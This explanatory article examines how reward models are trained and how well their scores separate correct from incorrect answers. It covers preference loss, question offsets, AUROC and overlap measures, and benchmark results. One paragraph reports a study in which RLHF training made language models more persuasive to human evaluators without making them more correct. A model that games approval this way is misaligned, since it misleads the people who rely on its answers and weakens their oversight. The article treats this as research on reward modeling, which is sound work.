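# Can reward-model scores tell correct answers from incorrect ones on unfamiliar tasks?

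## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for its scores to separate right from wrong answers?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for better answers. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need this number because most of what people ask a chatbot can't be scored automatically. An explanation of a tax rule, for example, has no built-in result like the win or loss at the end of a chess game. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gave the name "reward modeling" to one way around this problem, which is to fit a reward function to a user's feedback and then train a second system on it by reinforcement learning (trial and reward).

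Developers and researchers use the scores in three ways. In training, reinforcement learning adjusts a language model so that its answers get higher scores, as in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application to written text. In best-of-K selection, a developer samples K answers to one question and keeps the one with the highest score. In measurement, a researcher scores many answers and uses the average to grade the language model that wrote them. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same job of grading outputs.

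All three uses assume that when a question has a right answer, right answers score higher than wrong ones. This assumption is least likely to hold on material absent from the reward model's training data. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) identifies generalisation to unseen questions, answers and language models as the central obstacle in reward modeling.

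### From preference pairs to a score

Developers build a reward model out of a language model. A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a long list of numbers called the hidden representation. Its last layer, the unembedding matrix, turns that list into a probability for every token that could come next. To get a reward model, developers remove this layer and put a single column of weights in its place. Write x for the question, y for the answer, h(x,y) for the hidden representation at the last token and u for the new weights. The score is then

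r(x,y) = u · h(x,y),

one number per answer. OpenAI's researchers did this to a six-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes the same replacement in present-day models, so the basic construction has hardly changed.

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one question and a label for the preferred one. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairs. The dataset covered 33,000 prompts. The labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

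Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives step by step. Give every answer a hidden strength p greater than zero, and suppose that a judge picks answer i over answer j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Strengths must be positive but scores need not be, so write p = e^r. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) gives

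P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Training then looks for the weights that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, this amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)).

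If the two answers get equal scores, the predicted chance of the labeler's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the chance is 12% and the loss rises to 2.13. The slope of the loss is much steeper in the last case, so training changes the weights a lot for pairs scored in the wrong order and hardly at all for pairs with a wide gap in the right direction.

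This formula doesn't include correctness. It also doesn't depend on the absolute level of the scores, since adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change the loss. This free constant, called the question offset, becomes a problem when comparing answers to different questions. The InstructGPT team set the overall level by shifting the scores so that answers written by their own labelers averaged zero. The difference between two scores can be read as the log odds that a labeler prefers one answer to the other, but a single score has no such interpretation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises anyone who wants a probability from a single score to add a separate calibration layer.

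### Preference is not correctness

Developers can train a model called a verifier directly on correctness. It has nearly the same architecture as a reward model, but it is trained on answers labeled correct or incorrect, and it outputs an estimated probability that an answer is correct. A preference-trained reward model learns about correctness only to the extent that its labelers notice errors and count them against an answer.

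People often prefer correct answers. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset for training reward models, annotators rated answers from 0 to 4 on several attributes. Their ratings for helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.943, up from 0.853 in the earlier HelpSteer data. Both ratings came from annotators rather than an answer key, so an error they missed could have raised both. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) looked at the short justifications that annotators wrote for their choices. Words connected with correctness, such as "accurate", "wrong" or "missing", appeared in 62.4% of justifications for science and engineering questions and 55.1% for code. Counting words is a crude measure, but correctness is clearly a large part, though not all, of what people reward on technical questions.

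Labelers do not always prefer the correct answer, for several reasons. Their instructions may prioritize something else. InstructGPT's labelers were asked to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Labelers also disagree with each other (InstructGPT's agreed on 72.6% of comparisons), and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking and Blunsom, 2023) tested this by generating answers that varied in assertiveness, and found that assertiveness skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived. It also found that overall preference scores cover most kinds of error fairly well but under-represent factuality.

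*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration that human approval and correctness can differ. It distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator approves it, and what score it gets from the automatic reward that stands in for the human. The researchers trained language models by reinforcement learning against the automatic reward, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer to a reading-comprehension question and ten minutes to judge each program. On the reading questions, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points when the reward came from a general reward model and by 6.0 points when it came from a task-specific one. On programs, where the reward was for passing two simple tests, approval rose by 14.3 points. Correctness barely changed. Because this kind of training searches for answers that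 please, the experiment provides little evidence of how often approval and correctness differ on ordinary answers, but it does show that training can raise approval without making answers much more correct.

Good performance on preference data is therefore weak evidence about correctness, and the two need separate tests. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a benchmark with both kinds of test. One part contains 16,038 human votes between pairs of answers. The other contains 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable solutions, each with 32 answers that were sampled from one language model and marked right or wrong by a program. They assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. This is a reasonable ideal for a reward model, but a poor description of labelers who have only three minutes to judge.

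### What makes a task unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution means unlike the reward model's training data, in the questions, the answers or both. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish three forms of the shift:

- New questions within a familiar subject, either harder or in a different format. Olympiad-style problems are an example for a reward model whose training stopped at intermediate mathematics.
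- Answers from a new source. Language models differ in style: Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured reasoning steps, Qwen models longer answers. A reward model that has only seen one style may misjudge the other.
- A new subject, such as psychology or history after training on mathematics.

Real tests usually mix these kinds of unfamiliarity, and separating them takes deliberate design. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) separates them by translating only the prompts, only the answers, or both out of English. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes changes of wording, where a paraphrase or translation keeps the meaning, from changes of subject, from general chat to mathematics or code.

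Judging whether a task is unfamiliar to a reward model requires knowledge of its training data, which outsiders often lack. LeVine and colleagues note that reward-model training datasets "aren't always revealed or released", and for that reason did not try to measure distance from the training set. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) uses a reward model chosen partly because its training data were public, which suggests that public data are not the norm. Calling a benchmark out-of-distribution for a given reward model is therefore sometimes an unchecked assumption. Even full disclosure of the preference pairs would leave some doubt, because the underlying language model was trained on far more text than the pairs contain. LeVine and colleagues conjecture that multilingual pretraining made their translated texts less unfamiliar to the reward model than they appeared.

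### Measuring separation

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of answers to the same question in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half, so a reward model that gives every answer the same score gets 0.5, the same as guessing. "Better" can mean preferred or correct, so pairwise accuracy can measure either how well scores match preferences or how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. To measure the latter, Frick and colleagues drew five pairs per question, each with one right and one wrong answer.

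AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a reward model's scores detect correct answers. If every answer scoring above a cutoff is classified as correct, the curve plots the share of correct answers above the cutoff against the share of incorrect answers above it, as the cutoff moves from the top score to the bottom. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer outscores a randomly drawn incorrect one. For example, if two correct answers score 3 and 1 and two incorrect answers score 2 and 0, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every correct answer outscores every incorrect one.

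AUROC pools answers across questions, so the two answers it compares may belong to different questions, whereas pairwise accuracy compares answers to the same question. As a compromise, Frick and colleagues rescale each question's scores to run from 0 to 1 before pooling them.

Overlap is the area that the score distributions of correct and incorrect answers share. Draw both as curves with an area of 1 under each, f for correct answers and g for incorrect ones. At every score take the lower of the two curves, and add up the area beneath:

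overlap = ∫ min(f(s), g(s)) ds.

Overlap runs from 0 for fully separate distributions to 1 for identical ones. *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* notes that it does not change under smooth, strictly increasing transformations of the scores, such as doubling them all. AUROC has the same property. If someone had to sort equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers by score alone, their lowest possible error rate would be half the overlap.

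Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, not how well it ranks answers. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80 of the 100 days that were given an 80% chance of rain. For a reward model, subtracting the lower score in a pair from the higher and applying σ gives its confidence that the higher-scoring answer is better. LeVine and colleagues summarise calibration by the expected calibration error. They sort pairs into ten bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the pairs. Suppose 600 of 1,000 pairs fall in one bin, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the other 400 fall in another, with 0.65 for both. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

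A reward model can be well calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. If it gave every answer the same score, its confidence would always be 50% and, with ties counted as half, it would be right half the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Conversely, multiplying all scores by ten does not change pairwise accuracy, AUROC or overlap, but it pushes nearly every confidence towards 100%.

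### From AUROC to overlap

Papers report AUROC far more often than overlap, and readers can easily overestimate how much separation an AUROC implies. We can convert between the two by assuming that the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow normal distributions (bell curves) with equal spread. The distance between their means, measured in standard deviations, is called Cohen's d.

Draw one answer from each group and subtract the incorrect answer's score from the correct one's. The difference is again normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2, because the variances of two independent draws add. The chance that it is positive is

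AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* describes the same quantity as the "common language effect size", obtainable directly from d. For the overlap, note that two equal bell curves cross halfway between their means, at a distance d/2 from each. The shared area consists of one tail from each curve beyond the crossing point, so

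overlap = 2Φ(−d/2),

the formula that *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes, also gives. Three cases show how slowly overlap gives way:

| AUROC | Distance between means (d) | Overlap | Lowest error when sorting equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 86% | 43% |
| 0.79 | 1.14 | 57% | 28% |
| 0.92 | 1.99 | 32% | 16% |

At an AUROC of 0.79, the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers still overlap by more than half, even though the corresponding d of 1.14 is well above 0.8, the threshold for a large effect in Cohen's guidelines. Even at an AUROC of 0.92, someone who accepts or rejects answers by a score cutoff will be wrong about one time in six.

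The conversion between AUROC and overlap assumes that the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves with equal spread. If the spreads differ, it can be badly wrong. For example, if two bell curves have the same mean but the incorrect answers' scores are three times as spread out, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, yet the overlap is only about 52%, not the 100% the formula gives. The scores still carry information, because extreme values in either direction point to an incorrect answer, but picking the highest-scoring answer doesn't use it. With real scores, it is safer to estimate the overlap directly from the distributions and treat the formula as a rule of thumb.

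Statistical significance cannot replace any of these measures. A t-test checks whether two means differ by more than chance would produce. *Meaningful Associations Redux* explains that its result grows with the number of answers, whereas d does not. Suppose 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect answers have mean scores a tenth of a standard deviation apart. If the answers are independent, the t-statistic is 5, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. Yet the AUROC is only 0.53 and the overlap is 96%. Samples of this size are routine in this research (the benchmark by Frick and colleagues contains 81,760 marked answers), so a paper can truthfully report that correct answers score significantly higher on average even when an individual answer's score is almost useless for judging whether it is right.

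## Can scores be compared between one question and another?

Reward-model scores cannot, in general, be compared reliably between questions. Preference training teaches a reward model to rank answers to the same question, but it does not determine how scores for one question relate to scores for another. An answer about tax law that scores 3 may be worse than an answer about chess that scores 1. In practice, comparing scores between questions does provide some information, but how much depends on the reward model and the task.

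### Why preference training leaves the offset free

Take any reward model r and add a question offset c(x), which may depend on the question in any way at all but not on the answer:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x).

For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same question, the offset cancels:

r′(x,y⁺) − r′(x,y⁻) = r(x,y⁺) + c(x) − r(x,y⁻) − c(x) = r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻).

The loss depends only on this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss on every preference pair. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that they also have the same pairwise accuracy and pick the same answer in best-of-K selection. Someone could add 100 to the score of every answer about chess and subtract 100 from every answer about tax, and no number of preference pairs would reveal it. Shifting all scores so that they average zero, as the InstructGPT team did, doesn't solve the problem, because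 it fixes one number for the whole reward model, while c(x) is a separate number for each question.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what scores a reward model learns from one common kind of preference data. For each question, a language model writes K answers and a judge picks the best, which becomes the preferred answer. In the simplest version, the rejected answer is a fresh, independent sample from the same language model. With unlimited data, training then gives

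r(x,y) = log [P_best(y|x) / P_base(y|x)] + c(x),

where P_base is the chance that the language model writes y in a single try, and P_best is the chance that y comes out as the best of K. In words, the score measures how much more often an answer wins than it turns up, on a logarithmic scale, plus a constant that the data cannot determine.

The log ratio is not comparable between questions either. If each answer is rare, the ratio is close to K·F^(K−1), where F is the share of the language model's answers to that question that are worse than y. The score therefore depends on an answer's rank among the answers to its own question. With K = 4, an answer in the middle of the ranking gets log(4 × 0.5³) = −0.69 on every question. That answer is correct on an easy question where 90% of answers are correct, but wrong on a hard question where 10% are. These two answers would have the same score even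 if every c(x) were zero.

This formula is exact only when the rejected answer is independent of the preferred one. Developers more often take the rejected answer from the same K samples as the preferred one, at random or by choosing the worst. Pukdee and colleagues show that no exact formula exists in those cases, but that if the scores are bounded, the differences between them approach those given by a formula as K grows. If developers pick the rejected answer at random, that formula is the one above. If they pick the worst answer, P_worst, the chance that y is the worst of K samples, replaces P_base. The proofs also assume a judge who never makes a mistake.

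The loss doesn't determine the offset shared by all of a question's scores, but a trained reward model still ends up with some offset for each question. The model computes every score with the same weights, so it can't set each offset separately, and the offsets depend on how those weights process the question. They might be close to random, they might follow something irrelevant, such as the question's length, or they might follow how good the answers to a question tend to be. Each possibility would affect a comparison of scores pooled across questions very differently.

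### How offsets distort a pooled comparison

Suppose that a reward model's scores follow a simple rule:

score = question offset + 1 if the answer is correct + noise,

where the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. Compare a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The offset cancels, the average difference is 1, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71. The correct answer scores higher with probability Φ(1/0.71), so the within-question AUROC is 0.92.

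If the two answers instead come from different questions, and the offsets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, independent of correctness, the difference still averages 1. But its standard deviation is now √(2 × (0.5² + 2²)) = 2.92, and the AUROC falls to Φ(1/2.92) = 0.63. The overlap between correct and incorrect scores rises from 32% to 81%. The reward model still separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question as well as before, but a pooled test hides this.

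Offsets can also make the pooled AUROC too high. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers correct and an offset of +2, and half are hard, with 10% correct and an offset of −2. Suppose also that correct answers get no bonus, so the score is only offset plus noise. A randomly drawn correct answer comes from an easy question 90% of the time, and a randomly drawn incorrect answer comes from a hard question 90% of the time. In 81% of draws, the correct answer is from an easy question and the incorrect one is from a hard question, so the correct answer almost always scores higher. In 18%, both come from questions of the same kind, and each is equally likely to score higher. In the remaining 1%, the incorrect answer almost always scores higher. The pooled AUROC is therefore about 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, even though the reward model is useless for choosing between two answers to the same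 question.

| Scores in the example | Within-question AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Judges answers, no offsets | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Judges answers, offsets unrelated to correctness | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Judges answers, higher offsets on easy questions | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Cannot judge answers, higher offsets on easy questions | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a milder version of this overstatement on real data. Landesberg prompted GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to score four answers to each of 5,000 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores when all answers were pooled, but only 0.27 within questions. GPT-5 is not a trained reward model, so the free constant in the preference loss was not directly involved, but the same statistical reasoning applies.

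Differences between questions accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. A pooled correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between question averages and the correlation within questions. Here the within-question correlation has a weight of √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.22, so it contributes about 0.06 of the pooled 0.47. Nearly all the apparent agreement came from the judge's ability to identify which questions had good answers overall. That ability is real, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the four answers to one question. Coarse scoring made that choice even harder, since the judge gave both answers the same score in two thirds of pairs.

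### How large are the offsets in practice?

In an early test from December 2024, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025, *InfAlign*) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness preference data to score 100 answers to each of 10 randomly chosen questions. They plotted each answer's score against its rank among the 100. They call a score calibrated if it equals the share of the other answers to the same question that the answer beats, so if the scores were calibrated, the points for every question would lie on the same diagonal line. This definition doesn't involve correctness and isn't the usual meaning of calibration. For most questions, the points lay well off the line, by amounts that varied between questions.

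The variation between questions matters more here than the distance from the diagonal. If a reward model's scores followed the same bell curve on every question, they would also miss the diagonal, but a given score would correspond to the same rank each time. Because the mismatch differed between questions, the same score could indicate a top answer to one question and a middling answer to another. However, the test covered only ten questions and one reward model, and without correctness labels it could not show whether the differences reflected real differences in quality.

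Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made more informative measurements in October 2026 because they compared reward scores with human ratings of the same answers. They estimated what fraction of the variation in scores comes from differences between questions. The fraction is 0 if every question has the same average score, and close to 1 if answers to the same question all get about the same score.

On the HelpSteer2 validation set, differences between questions accounted for 0.34 to 0.64 of the variance in scores from six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For human helpfulness ratings the share was about zero, meaning that people rated the answers to different questions about equally on average. On the older HelpSteer data, the share ranged from 0.45 to 0.65 for 18 scorers and was 0.26 for the human ratings. The gap between scorers and people is less certain on HelpSteer because a single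 annotator rated each answer, and random error in ratings lowers the human figure. Correcting for this error raises the human figure to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable the annotators were, and the top of that range lies inside the range for the scorers.

These fractions are more realistic than the one in the worked example, where an offset standard deviation of 2 makes the between-question fraction 0.89 if half the answers to each question are correct. The pooled AUROC would be 0.84 with a fraction of 0.34 and 0.74 with a fraction of 0.65. Both are substantially below the within-question AUROC of 0.92, but well above the worked example's pooled AUROC of 0.63. These estimates assume that differences between questions are unrelated to correctness, which is too pessimistic for at least some reward models.

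Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this assumption by pooling 1,512 answers to 378 HelpSteer questions and keeping the 30% with the highest scores. The kept answers had an average human rating between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for answers chosen at random. They then subtracted from each score the average score of 12 other answers to the same question. This kept the order of answers within each question but removed differences between questions in the general level of scores. With the adjusted scores, the average rating of the kept answers fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. On IFEval, a benchmark where a program checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, the share of kept answers that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points.

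So a question's average score contained useful information about how good its answers were. But that average includes both the offset c(x) and the average quality of the answers, so this result does not show that the offset itself is informative. The HelpSteer results are also weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because four of the six reward models were trained on HelpSteer or HelpSteer2.

Some of the variation in scores between questions did not match human judgments of the answers. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divided the single-turn HelpSteer2 questions into a shorter and a longer half, all 17 reward models they tested gave lower average scores to answers to the longer half, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings of the answers hardly differed between the two halves.

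Score cutoffs also failed to carry over between datasets. For five of the six reward models, a cutoff that kept 30% of answers on one half of the HelpSteer questions kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. Better answers in HelpSteer2 may explain part of the increase. Carrying a cutoff from one reward model to another is even worse because, as Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) note in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, each model defines its own scale.

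### Putting questions on a common scale

One way to deal with question offsets is to rescale the scores after training, using several answers to each question. The other is to change the training so that it constrains the offsets.

The most thorough way to rescale scores is to rank them. Balashankar and colleagues replace an answer's score with the share of a reference language model's answers to the same question that score lower, counting ties as half. This rank lies between 0 and 1, keeps the order of the answers, and doesn't change if the original scores are stretched or shifted. If there are no ties, the ranks of the reference model's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on every question. The ranks have to be estimated by sampling answers from the reference model. By the paper's error bound, 100 answers are enough to place all ranks within 0.14 of their true values with 95% probability.

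Ranking the answers to each question discards the size of the gaps between them, so a narrow win looks the same as a wide one. It also discards every difference between questions, including real differences in answer quality. In the IFEval test, all six answers failed the strict check on 54 of the 541 questions. Ranking still puts one failed answer to each of those questions first, level with the best answer to a question where all six passed.

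Centring, the subtraction of a question's average score, keeps the gaps between answers to that question but removes more than the offset. In the worked example, with the one-point bonus for correct answers restored, the average on an easy question includes 0.9 points from the correct answers, so a correct answer sits at about +0.1 after centring. An incorrect answer on a hard question sits at about −0.1. The noise obscures that difference, so the pooled AUROC is 0.67, although the within-question AUROC is still 0.92. Centring recovers the full 0.92 only if the proportion of correct answers is the same on every question. It does at least reveal the reward model that can't judge answers at all, because that model's pooled AUROC drops from 0.90 to 0.50.

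The average also depends on which answers go into it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reference answers from two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When they centred on the Qwen answers alone, the rating of the kept set fell by a further 0.03 to 0.09 points.

Min-max scaling, which Frick and colleagues apply before computing AUROC, sets the lowest score on each question to 0 and the highest to 1. It removes differences between questions in both the level and spread of scores, but it is sensitive to extreme scores. For example, scores of 0, 4 and 5 become 0, 0.8 and 1. If the worst answer scores −15 instead, the middle answer moves to 0.95, though its original score and the best answer's are unchanged. Like ranking, min-max scaling also gives the best answer a 1 even when all the answers are bad.

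Training on absolute labels constrains the offset c(x). If h(x,y) is a rating for a single answer, the regression loss is the average of (r(x,y) − h(x,y))². Adding c(x) to the scores changes this loss, and training pulls each question's average score towards its average rating. Adding c(x) also changes the cross-entropy loss for verifiers, because each label records whether a single answer is correct, not whether it is better than another.

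Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated the effect by splitting the regression loss for each question into two parts. One part is the error in the differences between answers, and the other is the squared gap between the average score and the average rating. They trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on groups of four rated answers, using the correct average ratings, average ratings shuffled between questions, or no average term at all. They then kept the top-scoring 30% of answers to 1,123 new questions:

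| Training target | Average rating of kept answers | Within-question pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct averages | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled averages | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| No average term | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| Random choice of answers | 2.85 | – |

The model with no average term was the best of the three at comparing answers to the same question, but it selected a worse set of answers across questions than the model with correct averages. A separate experiment on pairs of answers from HelpSteer2 included ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Its within-question accuracy was 66.8%, close to the 68.1% for regression on the ratings, but the answers it selected across questions had an average rating of 3.04, compared with 3.22 for regression. This result is consistent with the algebra, which predicts that preference training can match regression within questions and still do worse across them.

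Absolute labels discard no information when the model scores an answer, but they need annotators who apply one standard to every question, which is harder than saying which of two answers is better. They also set the level of the scores only on the training questions, so the network has to extrapolate to unfamiliar ones and may do so badly. Of the six publicly released reward models, the three trained on ratings had between-question fractions of 0.34, 0.51 and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, not very different from the 0.45, 0.53 and 0.64 of the three trained on preferences.

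Another option is to keep the preference loss but compare answers to different questions, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes. The loss then includes c(x) − c(x′), which no longer cancels. The paper's main argument for this is that answers to different questions tend to differ more in quality, which makes the labels more reliable. With correctness labels the comparison is simple, since any correct answer beats any incorrect one. It is much less clear how a person should judge whether a good poem is better than a good tax explanation.

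### Reading a pooled histogram

Researchers often plot the scores from many questions in a single histogram, as Pukdee and colleagues do for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. If the plot has separate curves for correct and incorrect answers, it shows how well a single cutoff would sort answers from all the questions together. This is the relevant test for filtering a mixed dataset with one cutoff, since score offsets between questions affect the filtering too. But the plot can mislead someone who wants to pick the best of several answers to one question. Heavy overlap may come from offsets that vary between questions, and clean separation may come from a reward model that has learned to recognise easy questions.

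A report should therefore give the pairwise accuracy within questions alongside the histogram. If that accuracy is high and the curves still overlap heavily, differences between questions are the likely cause, and the scores remain usable for choosing among answers to one question. If it is close to 50% and the curves are well apart, the scores mostly distinguish between questions, not between answers to the same question. Pairwise accuracy can only use questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. In the IFEval test, all six answers passed on 218 questions and none passed on 54, so the calculation would leave out half the benchmark.

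This second number is still needed if the scores are rescaled before plotting, because scores in a centred histogram can overlap heavily just because some questions are harder than others. Liu and colleagues recommend treating single-answer scores as relative rankings unless someone has checked their calibration, which is a sensible default for any reward model trained on preferences.

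## How much do the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlap on tasks with checkable answers?

The scores of correct and incorrect answers overlap heavily for most tested reward models on tasks where a program can check the answer. In a broad test from October 2024, the overlap for the best reward model was roughly 57% on general-knowledge questions and 85% on graduate-level science questions. Some reward models did no better than guessing on code. Reward models from 2025 separate correct answers from incorrect ones better, but the evidence comes from a different benchmark, and it isn't clear how much of the gain reflects better judgement.

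### The 2024 baseline

Frick and colleagues call their benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations, or PPE. Its correctness half takes questions from five existing tests:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on general knowledge
- MATH, mathematics problems
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions with four options each
- MBPP-Plus, short programming tasks in Python
- IFEval, the test of explicit instructions

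Four language models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini) each wrote 32 answers to up to 500 questions per test. With some exceptions, the researchers discarded a question for a given model if less than 10% or more than 90% of that model's answers were correct. They then sampled about 128 of the remaining questions for each model on each test, giving the benchmark a total of 2,555.

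All 32 answers to a question come from the same language model, so a reward model can't do better by favouring a stronger model's answers. The errors are mistakes the language model made while trying to answer the question. Many earlier benchmarks created wrong answers by altering correct ones, and Frick and colleagues object that this changes what errors look like and where they occur.

The table gives the AUROC of six of the 13 reward models, along with a baseline that scores an answer by its length alone:

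| Scorer | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
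| Starling-RM-7B-Alpha | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Length alone | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The bell-curve formula converts Athene-RM-70B's results to an overlap of 57% on MMLU-Pro, 62% on MATH, 77% on MBPP-Plus, 85% on GPQA and 87% on IFEval. For Nemotron-4-340B, the overlap on MBPP-Plus is 99%. These conversions are rough because min-max scaled scores can't follow bell curves closely.

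Differences between questions are not the main cause of this overlap, because the scaling removes question offsets and the pairwise accuracies are just as low. Athene-RM-70B's pairwise accuracies are 0.77 on MMLU-Pro, 0.79 on MATH, 0.59 on GPQA, 0.68 on MBPP-Plus and 0.62 on IFEval, all within about 0.03 of its AUROCs. Each accuracy is based on about 2,560 pairs from 512 questions, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between two reward models could be chance, but the gap between 0.79 on MATH and 0.59 on GPQA is too large to be chance.

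GPQA was hard for every model tested, including language models that read both answers and picked the better one. Claude 3.5, the best of these judges, picked the correct answer in 86% of pairs on MATH but only 63% on GPQA. One likely reason is that the judge often can't solve the question itself. Another is that a language model guessing among four options gets a quarter of its answers right, so the question passes the filter, and a nonsensical derivation that happens to end on the right letter counts as correct. A reward model that scored the quality of the reasoning would rank such answers more or less at random, so part of the overlap on GPQA may come from the labels.

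On the code tasks in MBPP-Plus, three of the 13 reward models had an AUROC below 0.5, which means they tended to score incorrect programs above correct ones. Program length helps explain this. Longer programs were wrong more often, so a rule that scored shorter programs higher would have had an AUROC of 0.67, better than 12 of the 13 reward models. Nobody could have known to use that rule without knowing which programs were correct, but it shows how little most of the models' scores had to do with whether the code worked.

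Model size was also a poor predictor of mean AUROC. Nemotron-4-340B has more than 40 times as many parameters as Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B but a slightly lower mean AUROC. However, Athene-RM-70B scored higher than Athene-RM-8B (0.68 versus 0.62), so size may help when models are otherwise more similar.

### Some writers are harder to score than others

Frick and colleagues expected answers from a stronger language model to be harder to score, and GPT-4o-mini's mostly were. Averaged over the five tests, Athene-RM-70B's AUROC was 0.71 on answers by Llama-3-8B or Gemma-2-9B, 0.67 on Claude 3 Haiku's and 0.65 on GPT-4o-mini's. The scores of correct and incorrect answers therefore overlapped by about 70% for Llama-3-8B or Gemma-2-9B and 79% for GPT-4o-mini. All 13 reward models had their lowest AUROC on answers by either GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3 Haiku.

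Strength can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern differs between reward models. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B had its highest AUROC, 0.65, on Claude 3 Haiku's answers, while Nemotron-4-340B had its lowest, 0.56, on the same model's answers. A single AUROC for a reward model therefore leaves out a good deal of variation between the language models being scored, and a developer who plans to score a new model's answers has little basis for predicting which figure will apply.

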